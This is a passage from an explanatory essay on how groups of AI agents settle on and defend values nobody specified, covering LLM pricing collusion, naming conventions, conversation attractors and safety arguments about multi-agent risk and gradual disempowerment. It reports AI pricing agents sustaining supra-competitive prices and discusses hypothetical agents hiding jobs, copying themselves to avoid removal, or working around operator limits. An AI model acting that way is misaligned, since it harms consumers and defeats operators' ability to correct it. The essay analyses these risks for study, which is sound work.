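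Fish and colleagues tried two endings to these instructions, in 21 runs each. In the first, they told agents not to take actions "which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged agents to try aggressive options and reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both endings led to prices above the competitive level. The average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69 with the second ending and substantially higher with the first, where some runs went above the monopoly price. When asked whether a lower price would sell more, agents with the first ending answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the reminder in the second ending was not new information.

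Fish and colleagues also rewrote the second version of the instructions to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit. This change should have mattered more, because economic theory says impatient sellers find it harder to keep prices high, but the average price was again 1.69. An operator who wanted to lower the price by editing the instructions could not have predicted from the meaning of the edits which one would work.

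In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first ending. Prices averaged 1.79, with a median of 1.72. In separate work they found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

They did not force any of these agents to undercut, so the evidence that the agents defend a price is less direct. When a rival had charged 0.10 less in the previous period, an agent with the first ending charged about 0.01 less, and it also tended to stay near its own last price. Taking both tendencies together, if the rival cut its price by 0.20 for good, the agent would eventually come down by

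0.20 × 0.103/(1 − 0.484) = 0.04.

With the second ending, it would fall by less than 0.01. Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with reward and punishment. The pattern would also fit two sellers that gradually follow each other's prices, and it is much milder than the price wars between Q-learning algorithms.

They also rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average, while a sentence recommending undercutting made it 0.038 lower. This is good evidence that the written plans influence the price. But these effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned price wars. The agents' written concern about price wars may therefore account for only a small part of the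 high prices.

### Whether anyone designed the price

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes collusion as autonomous when it arises "without explicit human design to collude". Whether the price is designed depends on whether people specified, selected or maintained it. In these experiments, people specified profit as the aim but did not specify a price, and the price level came from the sellers' interaction. In a real market, a seller who tried both of Fish and colleagues' endings and kept the more profitable one would have selected a high price without asking for it. Regulators can select prices too. In simulations of battery operators, Abada and Lambin (2020) found that a regulator may be able to steer algorithms toward socially desirable outcomes by intervening while they learn. The regulator would have partly designed the result, although no seller's instructions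 mentioned it.

Den Boer and colleagues call the collusive strategies "pre-programmed" because they exist only because of the memory, available prices and declining exploration that the researchers chose. Those choices supplied a range of possible prices and a way of searching it, as Ashby did with his switches, but they did not determine the particular price. With identical settings, runs in which both sellers settled on the same price ended anywhere from 1.62 to 1.97.

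The same experiments test where the price came from in several ways. Rerunning the market gave different prices, which suggests that nobody had specified one. Changing the specification had a large effect. When Calvano and colleagues made the sellers less patient by lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from 85% to 16%, close to the 12% that sellers could get just from having to round the competitive price up to the nearest one available.

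The clearest result came when Calvano and colleagues paired each trained algorithm with a new partner. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The high price had therefore depended on the particular pair, since neither algorithm could reproduce it with a new partner without further learning.

More of the price appears to come from the agents themselves when they are language models. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent with the first ending against one with the second, the first agent charged less than it did against an agent with the same ending, but still more than its rival. Some of its high price may therefore come from an unintended preference learned in training, and that part of the price would be neither designed nor emergent. Fish and colleagues could look for such a preference by fixing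 the rival's price at 1.47 and seeing what the agent charged. Two later papers also study sellers that differ from each other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varies their patience and access to data, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) mixes different language models in one market.

Neither Calvano and colleagues nor Fish and colleagues fully reset their agents. The Q-learning algorithms kept their learned tables when they started from other prices, and the language models kept their market history when they received new plans.

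The tests are harder to run outside the laboratory. Studies of German petrol stations and Amazon sellers found evidence that pricing algorithms may raise prices, but such studies usually cannot identify the mechanism, according to the 2023 paper by Calvano and colleagues. In their 2020 paper, they suggest that competition authorities could demand a suspected seller's algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of its market. The authorities would also need the rival's algorithm, because the suspected seller's algorithm might at first charge close to the competitive price when paired with an unfamiliar one.

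## What experiments with groups of language-model agents show

Few experiments with groups of language-model agents test whether a group returns to a value after being pushed away from it. Researchers can test this with pricing algorithms by forcing one to undercut its rival and watching whether the old price comes back. Most researchers who study language-model groups start a group, leave it alone and record where it ends up, which can show that the group settles at a value but not that it would return to it if disturbed. Some also change the instructions, the members or the starting point, which gives evidence of where the value came from.

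### A bonus at the target and a rival peak

A designer's target competes directly with another value in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, a 2026 experiment by independent researcher Cheng Qian. Qian preregistered the experiment, publishing the predictions and the rules for judging them before running it.

Twenty copies of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among 16 positions in a row, numbered 0 to 15. Their prompts gave the payoffs and the positions of their neighbours. Position 0 was the target and paid a bonus. A rival payoff was zero there, rose steadily to a peak at position 12 and then fell. At position k it paid

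g(12 − |k − 12|),

where g is the slope, so the peak was worth 12g. There was also a reward of 1 for sharing a position with neighbours.

Qian ran each combination of three bonuses and three slopes eight times, for a total of 72 runs. Each run lasted 18 rounds, and only the last 12 counted. The table shows the number of runs in which the group settled at or very near the target.

| Bonus at the target | Rival peak worth 3 | Rival peak worth 8.4 | Rival peak worth 24 |
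|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 6 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 18 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

All 20 agents were at the target in every round that counted when the bonus was worth more than the peak, and nearly every group settled at or near the peak when the bonus was worth less. No group stayed spread out: the highest variance in any run was 4.85 and the median was zero, whereas agents scattered evenly over the positions would have had a variance of 21.25. Qian had predicted that a group's average distance from the target would change smoothly with the bonus and the slope. That prediction applied only to groups that stayed fairly scattered, so the experiment could not test it.

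Most groups chose the peak when the bonus was at most three-quarters of the reward at the peak, but not when it was at least twice that reward. No condition tested a ratio in between, so the data do not show exactly where the switch happens. The share of groups that choose the target might rise gradually across that range.

Agents that never interacted might also switch like this, since each could compare the payoffs and pick the better one. The exceptions are better evidence of interaction. With a bonus of 6 and a peak worth 8.4, seven groups ended near the peak and one near the target. An agent in the group near the target earned 6 plus its reward for company, but could have earned 8.4 by moving to the peak alone. If the reward for company was a flat 1, the agent gave up 1.4 points a round to stay with the others.

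Many groups that chose the peak settled one to three positions away from it. Qian had expected this, because the reward for company can outweigh the gain from moving closer. With a slope of 0.7, an agent in a cluster at position 13 earns 7.7 + 1 = 8.7, but would earn only 8.4 by going to the peak alone. If the whole cluster moved there together, each agent would earn 9.4. A flat reward of 1 for company does not explain every case. In each condition with a slope of 2, a single step towards the peak was worth 2, yet two of the eight groups settled near position 10. The agents may have earned the reward once for each neighbour they joined, or they may have stayed together for reasons other than the payoffs.

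Nobody specified position 10 or 13, so these clusters come closer to an emergent set point than anything else in the experiment. They seem to depend on how a group started. Qian used the same eight random seeds, the numbers that fix a simulation's random choices, in every condition. In three conditions, one group settled near the target, and it had the same seed each time. With another seed, the group's average position was between 14.5 and 14.9 in at least five conditions. This repetition points to the starting arrangement, which the seed would normally fix. Qian suggests that random variation in the model's early answers can decide where a group goes, but those answers varied from run to run, so they are a less likely explanation for the repetition.

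Qian then made two small changes to the condition with a bonus of 6 and a peak worth 8.4. When the bonus was raised to 6.5, even the group that had settled near the target went to the peak. Lowering the slope by the same 0.5, from 0.7 to 0.2, put all eight groups exactly on the target. Qian calls this comparison exploratory because the preregistered rule for judging it turned out not to apply. Qian interprets it as a sign that interventions either switch such a group to another value or have no effect.

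Both changes were 0.5 in the formula, but lowering the slope by that amount cut the value of the peak from 8.4 to 2.4, twelve times the increase in the bonus. A bonus of 18 had also brought every group to the target at the original slope. The comparison therefore shows that a change must be big enough to change which option has the higher payoff, but not that cutting the rival payoff works better than raising the bonus. The groups also started fresh under the new payoffs. A group already settled at the peak might stay there after the same cut, because the first agent to leave would no longer be with the others.

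The groups in the experiment settled at a position, but Qian did not push a settled group away to see whether it would return, so the experiment does not show that groups defend that position. Where they settled depended on the payoffs. Qian chose both the target and the rival peak, so both are designed values, although only the target was the intended result. Setting both payoffs to zero and keeping only the reward for being with other agents would be a better test for a set point that nobody designed.

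All the main results come from one author and one model. In an earlier attempt with a much smaller model, the agents stayed scattered under all nine combinations of payoffs, apparently because they could not interpret the payoffs.

### A crowded bar and a ring of cars

*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts a 1994 puzzle about a bar that people enjoy only when it is not too full. Twenty GPT-4o agents, with no payoffs and no task, moved around a 50-by-50 grid with a 10-by-10 bar in the middle. At each step an agent could stay put or move one square, send a message to agents nearby and write a short memory for its next step. The software counted the bar as crowded when 12 agents, or 60% of them, were inside. Agents inside were told whether the bar was comfortable, but the threshold was never mentioned.

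Most agents headed for the bar without being told in the prompt that they wanted to go. In all ten runs, attendance rose to the threshold and then tended to settle slightly above it, much as the computer pool's load settles above the operator's target.

Agents inside the bar responded to crowding, choosing to stay put 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% of the time when it was crowded. Outside, the figure rose from 39.0% to 81.2%, which Takata and colleagues interpret as waiting for the crowd to thin. The change outside is weaker evidence of a response to crowding, because agents there received no report on crowding and exchanged no messages with those inside. The bar was also empty at first, when most agents were still walking towards it, and full later, when some of those outside had formed their own groups. Agents outside might therefore have stopped moving without knowing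 that the bar was full.

The agents' response inside the bar is consistent with the group defending an upper limit on attendance. A stronger test would move five more agents into the bar and count how many left. To test where the limit comes from, Takata and colleagues could lower the software's threshold to eight without telling the agents. If attendance fell to just above eight, the limit would come from the software.

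The excess over the threshold has other sources. Agents that had been inside longer when the bar first became crowded were less likely to leave. Departures also began to fall several steps before agents first used hashtags such as "#positivity", so the hashtags probably did not cause the fall. The agents' attraction to the bar seems to come from training. When Takata and colleagues changed the word "bar" to "library", agents went in separately instead of gathering first. The final attendance therefore reflects both the limit the researchers chose and a liking for company in bars, which the researchers did not choose.

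A group can also miss a target given in every member's instructions. Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, put 22 simulated cars on a circular track 230 metres long. The language model GLM-4-Flash adjusted each car's speed every half second, with instructions to drive steadily at about 30 km/h (8.33 metres per second). The cars soon began to bunch up and spread out in waves, as human drivers had in a similar experiment in 2008. Their speed averaged 5.44 metres per second. Cars run by conventional controllers on the same crowded track drove steadily at 7.81 metres per second, so the lack of space explains only a small part of the shortfall.

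The speed of 5.44 is an average over cars that keep slowing down and speeding up. No car was aiming for it, and the group did not hold it. The study shows a group settling into a cycle, but it does not show the group defending an average speed.

Qi and Guan traced the source of the cycle by changing how many of the cars were model-driven. With two model-driven cars among the conventional ones, traffic flowed freely in all three runs. With five, traffic broke down in 6 of 11 runs, and with six, it broke down in all ten. Adding random variation to conventional cars produced much weaker waves. The models' decisions were inconsistent. At one moment, two cars had similar gaps ahead of them, but one chose to slow by 0.1 metres per second and the other to speed up by 0.5. Small differences like these closed some of the gaps until the automatic braking took over, and the braking spread backwards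 from car to car.

Another control would replay the models' recorded adjustments in shuffled order. If waves still formed, the size and timing of the adjustments would be enough to explain them, whether or not each adjustment suited the traffic at that moment.

### Conventions and the minorities that overturn them

Researchers have tested resistance more directly with conventions. In Ashery and colleagues' naming game, paired agents earn points for choosing the same name, and each agent remembers its last five games. Groups of up to 200 agents settled on a shared name and then kept it.

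To test how firmly a group held to the name it had settled on, Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always used a different one. Below a critical number of these agents, both names stayed in use. Above it, the whole group adopted the new name. In comparable experiments with people, the critical share was about 25%. Among language models it ranged from 2%, about one agent in a group of 48, to 67%.

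Some of this range may come from differences in procedure. The agents behind the 2% figure remembered three games instead of five, so a committed agent needed fewer meetings to replace those memories. For the other models, Ashery and colleagues counted only groups that switched within 30 rounds, and a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

The groups resisted a lasting disturbance, although no agent acted to protect the convention. An agent may keep using the old name because its memory still holds more successes with that name. The committed agents never left, so the experiment does not show whether a group that had fully or partly switched would have returned to its old name if they had left.

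Groups of one model, Llama 3.1, showed evidence of a return. When Ashery and colleagues filled the agents' memories with the weaker of two names, the one that rarely won by itself, the group switched to the stronger name without any committed agents. This is close to the reset test for the computer pool. No agent remembered the stronger name, so its return must have come from the model or the rules of the game. Groups of the other models kept using the weaker name until committed agents overturned it.

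### Measuring whether agents coordinate

A steady total can hide how a group's members produce it. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not see one another's guesses and did not know the size of the group. If they all reacted in the same way, the total tended to swing between too high and too low, so they needed to take different roles.

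Riedl used several measures of coordination. One asks how much better the group's total error predicts its own next value than the agents' separate guesses do:

S = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xₖ; V′).

V is the total error in one round, V′ is the error in the next, and Xₖ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target. The mutual information I(A; B) is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and the next total is too high exactly when their guesses differ. You can't predict whether the total will be too high from either guess alone, but you can from both. A positive S indicates this kind of joint effect. But S can miss other kinds of coordination. If ten agents all do the same thing, each guess provides the same information and the formula subtracts it ten times, so S can be negative for a closely coordinated group.

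Riedl compared the scores with scores from data shuffled in two ways. Swapping guesses between agents destroys any stable roles. Shifting each agent's guesses in time keeps that agent's own pattern but breaks its connection with the others.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a personality and a background, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Pooling the groups, Riedl found signs of joint effects under all three prompts. But only about 3.5% of individual groups showed a significant effect at the 5% level on the measure above, fewer than chance alone would normally produce, so the evidence about any particular group is weak. A related measure, of how well three agents together predict the next error, was above zero only with the third prompt, but success rates did not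 differ significantly between the prompts.

This is evidence that agents can become coupled and that a prompt can change how they are coupled. It doesn't show whether they would defend a value, because each game stopped as soon as the total was right. The experimenter's software picked the target number. The shuffling would still be useful to the operator of the computer pool. If it showed stable, complementary roles in the agents' records, the operator would know that replacing one agent could affect what the others do.

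### Conversations that end in the same way

Conversations between models can settle into recurring patterns without anyone giving them a target. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They represented each reply as a point in a 384-dimensional space, where replies with similar content lie close together. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies gradually moved towards a region typical of that model. For example, Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than other models did.

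The same pattern appeared when the agents had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, so the debate format does not explain it. Selected conversations also ended in similar regions when Ko and Geiping repeated them with three random seeds.

Ko and Geiping's score for how clearly the models differ is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the average squared spread of the model's own replies. They treat any value above one as a sign of separation. But the squared distance already includes the spread of both models' replies, so the score can never be below one, and two models with the same average and the same spread would score 2. The reported scores range from 1.5 to 4.1.

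Pairing different models gives better evidence. A model usually ended up part of the way from its own typical region to its partner's. GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67% of the way on average, and Claude Haiku only 27%. This only partly resembles the compromise between the two motors on the rail, because the final replies also lay well off the line between the two regions, by around 80% of the distance separating the regions.

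The models in these conversations settled, and changing their partners affected where they settled, so the end state depends partly on which models take part. Ko and Geiping did not interrupt a settled conversation, so they did not test whether the models would return to the same state.

In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) interrupted settled text, mostly with a single model that read and continued its own output. GPT-4o-mini ran for 30 steps, and partway through Kaplanski inserted between 5 and 400 tokens (400 tokens is about 300 words). Kaplanski then sorted the results into clusters of similar text.

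When Kaplanski inserted nothing, two runs from the same prompt still ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. With an insertion, the figure rose to at most about 67%, so the inserted text accounted for only about 32 percentage points. Without the runs that had no insertion, an investigator would have attributed twice as many changes to the insertion as it caused. At 400 tokens, only 36% of runs left their original cluster after the insertion and were still outside it at the end.

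Much of the apparent recovery in these runs happened because the model could no longer see the inserted text, not because it tended to return to its original topic. It could see only the last 12,000 characters, and the inserted text usually dropped out of view before the end. When Kaplanski let the model see everything, about half of the runs stayed off the original topic after an insertion of 400 tokens, and 75–80% did after 1,500.

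Disturbance tests can be hard to interpret when agents have limited memories. If the computer pool's load returns to 65% a week after the operator changed it, the agents may have corrected the change, or they may have lost their records of it and gone back to old habits. The operator could compare them with agents that keep full records, and with an undisturbed copy of the pool.

### The objection that training explains the result

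Most of these groups consist of copies of one model, so when the agents agree on something, each might have chosen it alone. This clearly happened when Ashery and colleagues' agents could choose any letter and settled on A.

In 2025 Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg made a related objection to the naming game as a whole. They argued that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce an outcome described there. When they showed a model the instructions, it identified the game as a coordination game, recommended repeating any choice that had succeeded and predicted that the players would quickly agree.

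Ashery and colleagues argued in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that this knowledge could not have produced a group-wide convention. Every model they questioned answered as if it were playing against a single opponent. If each agent had followed the strategy in the model's answer and kept the first name that worked, different pairs would have kept different names. They also argued that agents following a memorised script would not have switched to the name used by a committed minority.

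The first argument is stronger. Agents that give in to a minority are responding to what happens in the game, but they could have learned to respond that way from their training. Training data might well lead models to recognise the game and expect agreement, but it would be unlikely to lead them to agree on the name M rather than Q.

A better control is to measure the agents' preferences before they interact. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* does this for four models and 11 pairs of words, using simulated agents whose choices follow probabilities taken from the real models. The four models had nearly identical initial preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups of 24 Qwen or Phi agents converged on "her", and groups of GPT or Llama agents on "his". For another pair, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more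 favoured "gay", so the agents' initial preference cannot explain the group's choice.

Ashery and colleagues found one way this can happen. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M had no significant preference at first, but they treated the letters differently after two failed games. An agent that had played M and then Q, and had failed to match its partner both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next in only 45%. The two figures would have been the same if the agents had treated the letters alike.

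Training and interaction are therefore compatible explanations of the convention. Training gives each copy a rule for responding to its experience, and interaction determines what that experience is. Barrie and Törnberg were right to look to training, since the agents all have the same rule and nobody knows exactly how they learned it. The convention is still emergent, because nobody specified it and a single agent with no history does not favour it.

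In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the two contributions separately. In 9,600 groups, agents with different backgrounds or expertise exchanged messages about mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. The statistical model gives each agent a built-in leaning on each question and adds a push from every other agent whose messages that agent reads. They estimated both from how opinions changed.

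The pushes were not close to zero, as they would be if built-in leanings explained everything. On mathematics problems, the agents with the correct answer pushed hardest. With two of the four language models, 11–12% of groups lost or reversed a clear initial majority. On political statements, discussion often moved groups to the right, which El and colleagues attribute partly to biases in the underlying models that the exchanges amplified. However, separating built-in leanings from influence is only as reliable as the statistical model used to do it. A leaning that every agent has, but that shows only after it has read a few arguments, could look like influence from the others.

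Other studies control for specific kinds of shared bias. Qian gave each agent its own shuffled labels for the 16 positions, so a shared preference for one label could not have made the agents converge. They may still all have reasoned about the payoffs in the same way. Changing the bar to a library exposed an assumption the agents shared. Replacing some of the model-driven cars showed how many it took to start the waves.

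Both studies of the naming game used copies of a single model in each group, so another control would be to mix models. For example, Qwen and GPT agents could play together, choosing between "her" and "his". If the winning word depended on the proportions of the two models, the group's convention would be a compromise between their different rules. If the same word won whatever the proportions, testing each model separately would not have been enough to predict the result.

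Experimenters' instructions can also give agents something in common. *In Search of Machine Normativity* points out that a model is likely to recognise the sentence "You are participating in a public goods game" from its training data. Stating the payoffs settles in advance what is at stake. An agent that buys supplies for a company may be told only to get a good deal. It may also try to help the seller's agent, without a score for weighing the two aims. Its training would then influence the prices such agents agree on more than it influences choices in a game where the experimenter has put a number on every outcome.

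## Whether the origin of a target matters for safety

Suppose a hospital shares the computer pool, and at a load of 65% some of its urgent scans come back late. The operator can measure the delays and how strongly the agents defend that load without knowing where the 65% target came from. The origin is worth investigating only if it affects how much harm the load does, how hard the load is to change, or who is responsible for it.

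### Targets that outlast the agents

An operator can correct a specified target by editing the instruction. If the load comes from the agents' habits, that edit may do nothing, and replacing a single agent may not help much either. In the mixed pool, where fifteen agents aim for 60% and five prefer 80%, replacing one of the five with an agent that aims for 60% lowers the group's set point by only one percentage point. A convention can be even harder to remove. If each newcomer copies the agents already there, the convention could survive even if the operator replaces all twenty agents, one a week.

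In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) argues that humanity could be threatened by robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to play out whichever agents carry out their steps. One of his examples is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

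In Critch's main story, companies adopt AI tools that automate management, and companies that don't adopt them fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, and eventually they use up resources that people need to survive. Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of becoming irrelevant. The ending is the same each time because competitive pressure acts as a control loop that keeps the process on course, so correcting or shutting down one AI system or company might not be enough. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote in a comment posted as tkgilbert that market structure explains such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms.

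Production in this story has no set point, since it keeps growing. The closest thing to a defended value is the low level of human control. A company that brought back human managers would lose business to its rivals, and a country that tightened its rules would have to loosen them or fall behind.

Critch supports the argument with stories and analogies, not with data or a formal model. One reviewer of the post objected that it assumes much of the economy always adopts the most efficient option, and argued that large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers can rebel. The stories also make it hard to separate the effect of competition from the effect of faulty agents, because the companies' real objectives came from training and are hard to inspect. Critch recommends both reducing competitive pressure and improving individual systems.

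The processes that Critch says can survive the replacement of their agents need not be emergent. A script that restarts agents whenever the load passes 70% would keep working after the operator replaced all twenty agents. Critch also points out that some agent-agnostic processes are good, citing organisations that run hazardous operations reliably.

### Goals that tests of single agents miss

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) worry that a group could acquire a goal that none of its members has. They imagine moderation bots on a social network, each programmed only to increase engagement or to filter out posts that users dislike. Together, the bots might systematically shift users' political views. Like Dennett, Hammond and colleagues attribute a goal to a group when this helps predict what the group will do.

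Their main practical point is that developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, which would not reveal such a goal. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that agents that behave well alone can drift into collusion together, and *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) concludes that controlling every component doesn't guarantee control of the network.

Experiments, including some on pricing algorithms, have produced evidence of collusion, but Hammond and colleagues describe their discussion of emergent goals in a fuller sense as speculative. It is the only part of their survey of risks without a case study, and in early 2025 they knew of no example among advanced agents. Their closest example was a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central coordination.

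If the bots did shift users' views, the company could probably reduce the effect by changing what it rewarded the bots for. Noticing the shift would be harder, since no bot's instructions mention politics. In a case like this, the origin of the goal matters more for finding the problem than for fixing it.

### Who has to answer for the harm

A person who writes a harmful target into an instruction is the obvious one to hold responsible, but there may be nobody to hold responsible for a target that emerged. Hammond and colleagues explain that legal liability often depends on a failure to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user intended a harm or should have expected it, both might escape liability, and courts have decided few cases about what people should expect of AI agents. Under joint and several liability, a victim can claim the full amount from any one of the parties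 at fault. This rule makes it easier to divide responsibility among several owners of agents, but only once a court has found somebody at fault.

For liability, whether the harm was foreseeable matters more than whether the target was emergent. An operator who has known about the late scans for a month and left the agents running cannot call the harm unexpected, even if nobody chose the 65% target. Someone who did choose a target might not be liable if it caused harm in a way that nobody could have predicted.

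### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the concern to whole societies. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them productive, and one that relies on human soldiers has to avoid giving orders they would refuse. If AI systems replace these workers and soldiers, those reasons weaken. Companies and governments that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't, and economic power brings political influence, so a loss of human influence in one area spreads to others.

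According to Kulveit and colleagues, this could happen even if every AI system followed its own specification exactly, and people could permanently lose control of their future. By their figures, labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, which shows how much the economy has depended on human work. They also point to states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens less and can act more independently of them. This evidence makes it plausible that institutions stay responsive to people because they depend on them. It is weaker evidence about how quickly AI would end that dependence, or whether people would find other ways to keep control.

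Nobody chose 60% as labour's share of income. If the share has stayed there only because machines could not replace most workers, it is a settling point, and it will move when machines can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues are therefore worried about losing an arrangement that has served people well even though nobody designed it. Their argument supports the claim that undesigned outcomes are hard to correct, but it also counts against treating emergence itself as the danger, since the arrangement they want to keep is emergent.

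They do describe something like gain. Larger restrictions on AI meet stronger resistance because the more burdensome a restriction is, the greater the incentive to get around it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the opposition that would slow the process down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, sometimes before the change they fear has arrived. The objection goes too far, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protests and revolution, and argue that AI would weaken all of them. The disagreement is about whether the remaining opposition would be strong enough to offset the incentives, which neither paper estimates.

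### Designed targets can be worse

The argument that a target's origin doesn't matter for safety is that harm depends on what a group defends and how strongly. At a load of 65%, the hospital's scans are late whether the operator chose that load, the agents drifted into it, or it counts as the group's own purpose.

Some of the most dangerous targets are designed. Hammond and colleagues describe Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built to guarantee nuclear retaliation if an attack incapacitated its leaders. Critch imagines two countries that each program their defences to answer any attack with annihilation. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened, and both systems then act as programmed. But many emergent outcomes are harmless, such as a group of agents settling on the name M. Others are useful. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee, which people in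 rich cities can reliably buy because countless farmers, hauliers and baristas each pursue their own interests.

The strength of the regulation also matters, and its effect is the same whether the target was designed or emerged. To lower the pool's load by ten points, an operator has to cancel 20 points' worth of work if the agents have a gain of 1. At a gain of 9, the operator has to cancel 100 points' worth, as long as the agents have other jobs to bring forward.

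Origin might matter for safety because designed targets are often easier to change, but this is not always so. Perimeter's designers deliberately made it hard to call off, because a threat deters better if nobody can withdraw it. Training can also produce behaviour that differs from what the designers specified. Pierucci and colleagues recount an experiment with a video game called CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they ignored the coin and ran to the end. Rewriting the reward would not correct these agents unless someone also retrained them.

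But some emergent values change readily when the rules change. Qian's groups settled at a different value when the incentives changed enough. Hammond and colleagues mention evidence that changing the smallest step by which a share price can move may make collusion between trading algorithms less attractive. An exchange could make this change without setting any price. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) notes that people design the protocols through which language-model agents interact and can therefore redesign them.

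Knowing the origin is therefore useful mainly because it suggests what would change the value. The operator should start by changing the instruction if the load came from one, or the rules the agents work under if it came from their habits. Either change may not work, so the operator still has to check that the load moves.

### Regulation without a plan

A group that defends a virtual set point might be less dangerous than an agent with the same value as its goal, because the group can't plan how to maintain it. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the ability to plan makes agents more useful but more harmful if their goals are bad. An agent with the goal of keeping the load at 65% might notice that the operator was about to remove it, and hide its jobs or copy itself to another machine. The mixed pool wouldn't take steps like these if the operator removed the five agents that prefer 80%.

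A group without a represented goal can oppose only the disturbances that its members' habits already oppose, so an unfamiliar intervention has a good chance of working. Hammond and colleagues suggest that this safety advantage might not last, since agents that came to rely on one another might develop self-preservation as a group goal. They give no example of this among AI agents.

But regulation can be harmful without anyone planning it. Customers of the Q-learning sellers would have paid high prices even though neither seller had set out to form a cartel. Kulveit and colleagues likewise say that disempowerment can happen without deliberate action by AI systems, if people and institutions simply follow their local incentives.

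The members may also be able to plan even if the group can't. Suppose each of the twenty agents wants to finish its own jobs quickly, and the operator introduces a limit on the shared machines. Each agent might find a way around the limit, and the load would return to 65%. The operator would then face intelligent resistance even though none of the agents cared about the load. Searching the agents' plans for ways around the limit might reveal the problem, but searching for the figure 65% would find nothing.

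### Holding a group to its original goal

One response is to give the group an explicit goal and keep checking that the group is pursuing it. Wang and colleagues, who applied the thermostat's scheme to a language-model agent, propose this as part of a framework they call agent cybernetics. They want to prevent goal drift, in which an agent loses track of its original task as intermediate results and error messages pile up in the text it works from. For example, an agent asked to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models may end up comparing ways of writing prompts.

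Wang and colleagues propose a remedy with two loops. A fast loop keeps the agent on its current goal by repeating the original task at intervals (every 20 to 50 steps in their example of a coding agent) and by making it plan again when it strays. If the agent keeps straying, a slow loop reconsiders the goal and may restate it, break it into smaller ones or ask a person for clarification. In a group, agents may temporarily depart from their own goals to serve a shared one, while a coordinator keeps the whole system within its limits and a separate verifier looks for deviations that the agents can't detect in themselves. Their position paper reports no experiments on whether the two loops work.

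One proposed monitor would detect drift in a research agent by comparing each new search query with the original question and raising an alarm when the similarity falls below a threshold. This could reveal that one agent has strayed from the question, but it would not reveal a virtual set point, because every message in the mixed pool could be about keeping the load at 60% or 80% while the group held it at 65%. A monitor for a group therefore has to measure what the group does as well as what its members write.

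Even an accurate measurement of how far a group is from its target would not show whether the group was defending a new target. Suppose the target load is 60% and an alarm sounds when the load is more than 4 percentage points away. The table compares four groups. Those that regulate the load have a gain of 9.

| Group | Load now | Alarm | Load after the operator cancels 20 points of work | Load after the instruction changes to 50% |
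|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing regulates the load | 65% | Yes | 45% | 65% |
| Agents aim for the instructed 60% but face too much demand | 65% | Yes | 63% | 56% |
| Agents' habits hold the load at 65% | 65% | Yes | 63% | 65% |
| Agents' habits hold the load at 61% | 61% | No | 59% | 61% |

The same alarm goes off for the first three groups, although only the third is defending a new value. It does not go off for the fourth, which is also ignoring its instructions but happens to hold a load close to the target. The operator would discover this only when they needed a different load. To tell the four groups apart, the operator has to disturb the load and change the instruction.

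Wang and colleagues' fast loop could supply some of this evidence. If repeating the original task brings the load back to 60%, the agents had probably lost track of the task. If the load stays at 65% after many reminders, something else may be holding it there. However, Wang and colleagues treat repeated failure as a sign that the task has changed or that the goal needs restating. If a group responded by revising its goal to 65%, it would make the emergent value official and stop registering it as an error.

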